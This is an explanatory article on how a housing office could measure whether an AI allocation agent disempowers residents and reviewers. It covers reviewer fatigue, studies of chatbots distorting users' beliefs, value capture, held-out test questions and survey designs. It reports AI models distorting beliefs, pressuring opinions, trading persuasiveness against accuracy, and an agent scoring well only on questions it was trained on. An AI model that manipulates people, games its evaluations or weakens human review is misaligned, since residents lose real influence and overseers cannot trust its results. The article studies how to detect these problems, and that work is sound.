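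Human reviewers may get worse the longer they use the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention and lose skills they would need to take over. It recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that reliance on advice can grow with use, so a single check at launch can miss the problem. The office should repeat its test every few months, using errors of the same difficulty each time.

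Planted errors are also limited because they mostly represent failures the tester expected, according to a reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. Oversight can also fail after a reviewer has noticed a problem, because the organisation fears liability or responds slowly. The office can check for this by recording how long it takes to correct a decision after a reviewer objects.

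### The power of individuals and organisations

People can lose influence over their own decisions even if the institution's procedures stay the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Under this definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

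The researchers used Claude models to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

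Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed that a user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made comments like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

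Individual disempowerment can distort what an institution hears from the public. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment doesn't express that person's position. If thousands of residents commented on a housing plan this way, the council would learn little about what they value, despite the high participation.

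Asking users whether they are satisfied would not solve this, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some users may want to defer to an AI, but an office that trained its agent on these ratings could encourage the behaviour it should be trying to detect.

Organisations can gain power over one another too. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the power that academia, civil society, the technology sector and government have over each other. For each pair, the index would describe the resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what both sides lose as a result. For example, the company that supplies the housing agent owns the model and can change its price or version. That gives it power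 over the office, especially if switching suppliers would take a year.

The index could show that residents had lost power to a supplier rather than to an AI system. It is still a proposal, and Kim and colleagues want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators through repeated rounds of questions. They also warn that the dimensions of power may not be comparable, so a single total for each organisation could be misleading.

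Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain, whether or not they have those goals now. With the exponent that they suggest, the formula is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the chance that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, reduced for any delay. Someone who could be sure of getting any one of four outcomes has a power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone with only an even chance of getting whichever of the four they chose has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as someone with one certain outcome.

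Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for AI systems, but the housing office could also base a test on it. The office could give a copy of the agent five very different sets of council rules, including some that nobody currently wants, and check whether the ranking follows each set. If the ranking hardly changed, residents would have little power over it, even if they liked the current result.

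### When residents move towards the system

Suppose an agent recommends option A in 70% of cases and 50% of residents prefer A, so the total variation distance is 0.20. A year later, the agent still recommends A in 70% of cases, but 60% of residents now prefer it, so the distance has halved to 0.10.

If the office keeps its old survey and a record of the agent's old answers, it can tell whether the agent or the residents changed. Today's agent is still 0.20 from last year's survey, so it has not moved closer to what residents wanted then. Last year's agent is 0.10 from today's survey, so the change in residents accounts for the whole improvement. Tests of responsiveness can also mislead, because the council will look responsive if it adopts a policy that the agent first persuaded residents to want.

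Experiments show that AI can shift people's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions people expressed and their answers to a survey afterwards. A housing agent that helps applicants fill in forms could have a similar effect if it kept suggesting that they describe their need in terms of danger.

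The experiment shows that the office should not assume residents' answers are independent of the software they use. It does not show how long such effects last, or whether an agent that only ranks files would produce them.

### When a score replaces the value behind it

A system can also affect people's values without arguing for anything. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes cases in which people have rich or unsettled values, an institution offers a simple version of them, and the simple version comes to dominate their decisions. One example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the ranking, students often asked which school's mission suited them. Afterwards, according to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, most seemed to take for granted that they should attend the highest-ranked school that would accept them.

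People can use a score without value capture. A caseworker might use the housing score to sort files quickly, while regularly checking that it still picks out the people in most danger. Nguyen would count this as controlled use of a proxy, because the caseworker can change or discard the score when it stops serving her values.

Value surveys may miss a subtler form of this problem, which Nguyen calls application capture. A caseworker may still say that she cares most about people in danger, and mean it, but decide who is in danger by looking at the score. Her survey answers would stay the same, and only her judgements of particular cases would change.

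To detect this, the office could give respondents descriptions of households whose scores don't match the danger they face. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner on a friend's sofa gets no points for sleeping outdoors, while a man sleeping in a tent on a safe campsite gets five. The office could show the scores to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and hide them from the rest. If those who saw the scores ranked the man above the woman much more often, the scores were affecting their judgement.

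They might have assumed that the score contained information missing from the description. The office can test this by explaining exactly how it calculates the points and asking again. People who then change their answers were probably treating the score as evidence. Value capture is a more likely explanation for those who still follow the points, although some may have a good reason of their own to put the man first. Nguyen's argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how common value capture is, so the office would need its own data.

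### Training on the test

The office could also improve its score without making the agent any more representative. If it trained the agent on residents' answers to its 40 questions and then tested it on the same questions, a distance near zero might show only that the agent had learned those answers.

The usual remedy is to keep some questions out of training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the distance is 0.03 on the 30 questions used in training and 0.19 on the 10 held back, while random guessing gives 0.25 on both sets. The agent has learned a little about residents in general, but most of the apparent improvement applies only to questions it has already seen.

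Holding back questions isn't enough if they are close paraphrases of the training questions. The office should have someone outside the development team write new questions, preferably about situations the training did not cover. It should also test how the agent ranks households, because the rankings may not have changed when its answers did.

The office needs a fixed set of questions for residents, to track whether their opinions change over time. It also needs fresh questions each year for both residents and the agent, because later models may have learned the questions it has already published.

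### Baselines, comparison groups and panels

To tell whether the agent changed residents' opinions, the office has to estimate what they would have thought without it. It should survey them before the launch, and ideally before announcing the plan, since publicity alone could affect the answers. Once every applicant has used the agent, the office can no longer collect this baseline.

It also needs a comparison group of people who have not dealt with the agent. Suppose support for option A rises from 50% to 60% in districts that use it, and from 50% to 57% in districts where caseworkers still decide. The estimated effect is then

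(60 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 3 points

Without the comparison, the office would have blamed the agent for the whole 10-point rise. The calculation assumes that opinion in the two sets of districts would have changed by the same amount without the agent. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a well-known shelter opened only in the districts with the agent.

People who choose to use an AI system may differ from those who don't. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares how fairly recruitment at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, treated men and women when recruiters checked AI recommendations and when they didn't. Because checking was optional, some of the difference in fairness could come from the recruiters or the jobs. The housing office could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide whether each applicant gets advice from the agent or from staff.

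Detecting small effects requires large samples. If the office surveyed 1,200 people in each set of districts before the launch and a different 1,200 in each afterward, the margin of error on the 3-point effect would be nearly 6 points. A panel, in which the same people answer both times, would be more precise. If their answers had a correlation of 0.6 between rounds, the margin would fall to about 3.6 points, which is still too wide to rule out no effect.

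A panel also shows changes that don't appear in the totals. A rise from 50% to 60% could mean that 10% of residents switched to A, or that 25% switched to it and 15% switched away. In the second case, the agent might be persuading some residents and annoying others. But people drop out of panels, and those who remain may think more about housing because someone keeps asking them about it. The office can interview a fresh sample in each round to check whether the panel has become unrepresentative.

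Comparison groups get harder to find as AI spreads. Applicants who get advice from staff may have friends who use the agent, or may ask a commercial chatbot built on the same model. Comparing the two groups would miss any influence that reached both equally. At the scale that worries Kulveit and colleagues, there might be no unexposed group left, which makes old surveys and places that adopt AI late especially valuable.

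### Telling persuasion from learning

Some of the agent's influence may be welcome. Suppose Luis has waited nine years and thinks waiting time should come first. Then the agent tells him that six people on the list died outdoors last winter, and he now puts danger first because he has learned a fact that matters to a value he already had. If the agent had instead repeatedly told him that decent people put danger first, it would have pressured him without giving him new information.

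Facts can change people's minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people who believed conspiracy theories and present evidence against each person's specific claims. Belief in those theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged nearly all of the model's sampled claims to be true. But in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

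The office could run an experiment to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of talking with the agent. It would give one group of residents no information, another a leaflet of checked facts, and a third a conversation with the agent about the same facts. If support for putting danger first were 50%, 56% and 60% in the three groups (invented figures), the facts would account for about 6 points and the conversation for 4 more. Those 4 points could come from pressure or from a clearer explanation, so the office should also test how well each group understood the facts.

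A fourth group could talk with a copy of the agent instructed to argue for waiting time, using equally accurate facts. If that reduced support for danger to 40%, the agent could move people about equally far in either direction. Residents' new opinions would then depend heavily on who wrote the agent's instructions, even though everything it told them was true.

Finally, the office can show everyone the best case for the other side and ask them again three months later. If most of those who changed their minds still hold the new view and can explain it in their own words, the office has fairly good reason to treat it as theirs. If support has fallen back to 51%, the pre-launch survey is probably the better guide to what residents value.
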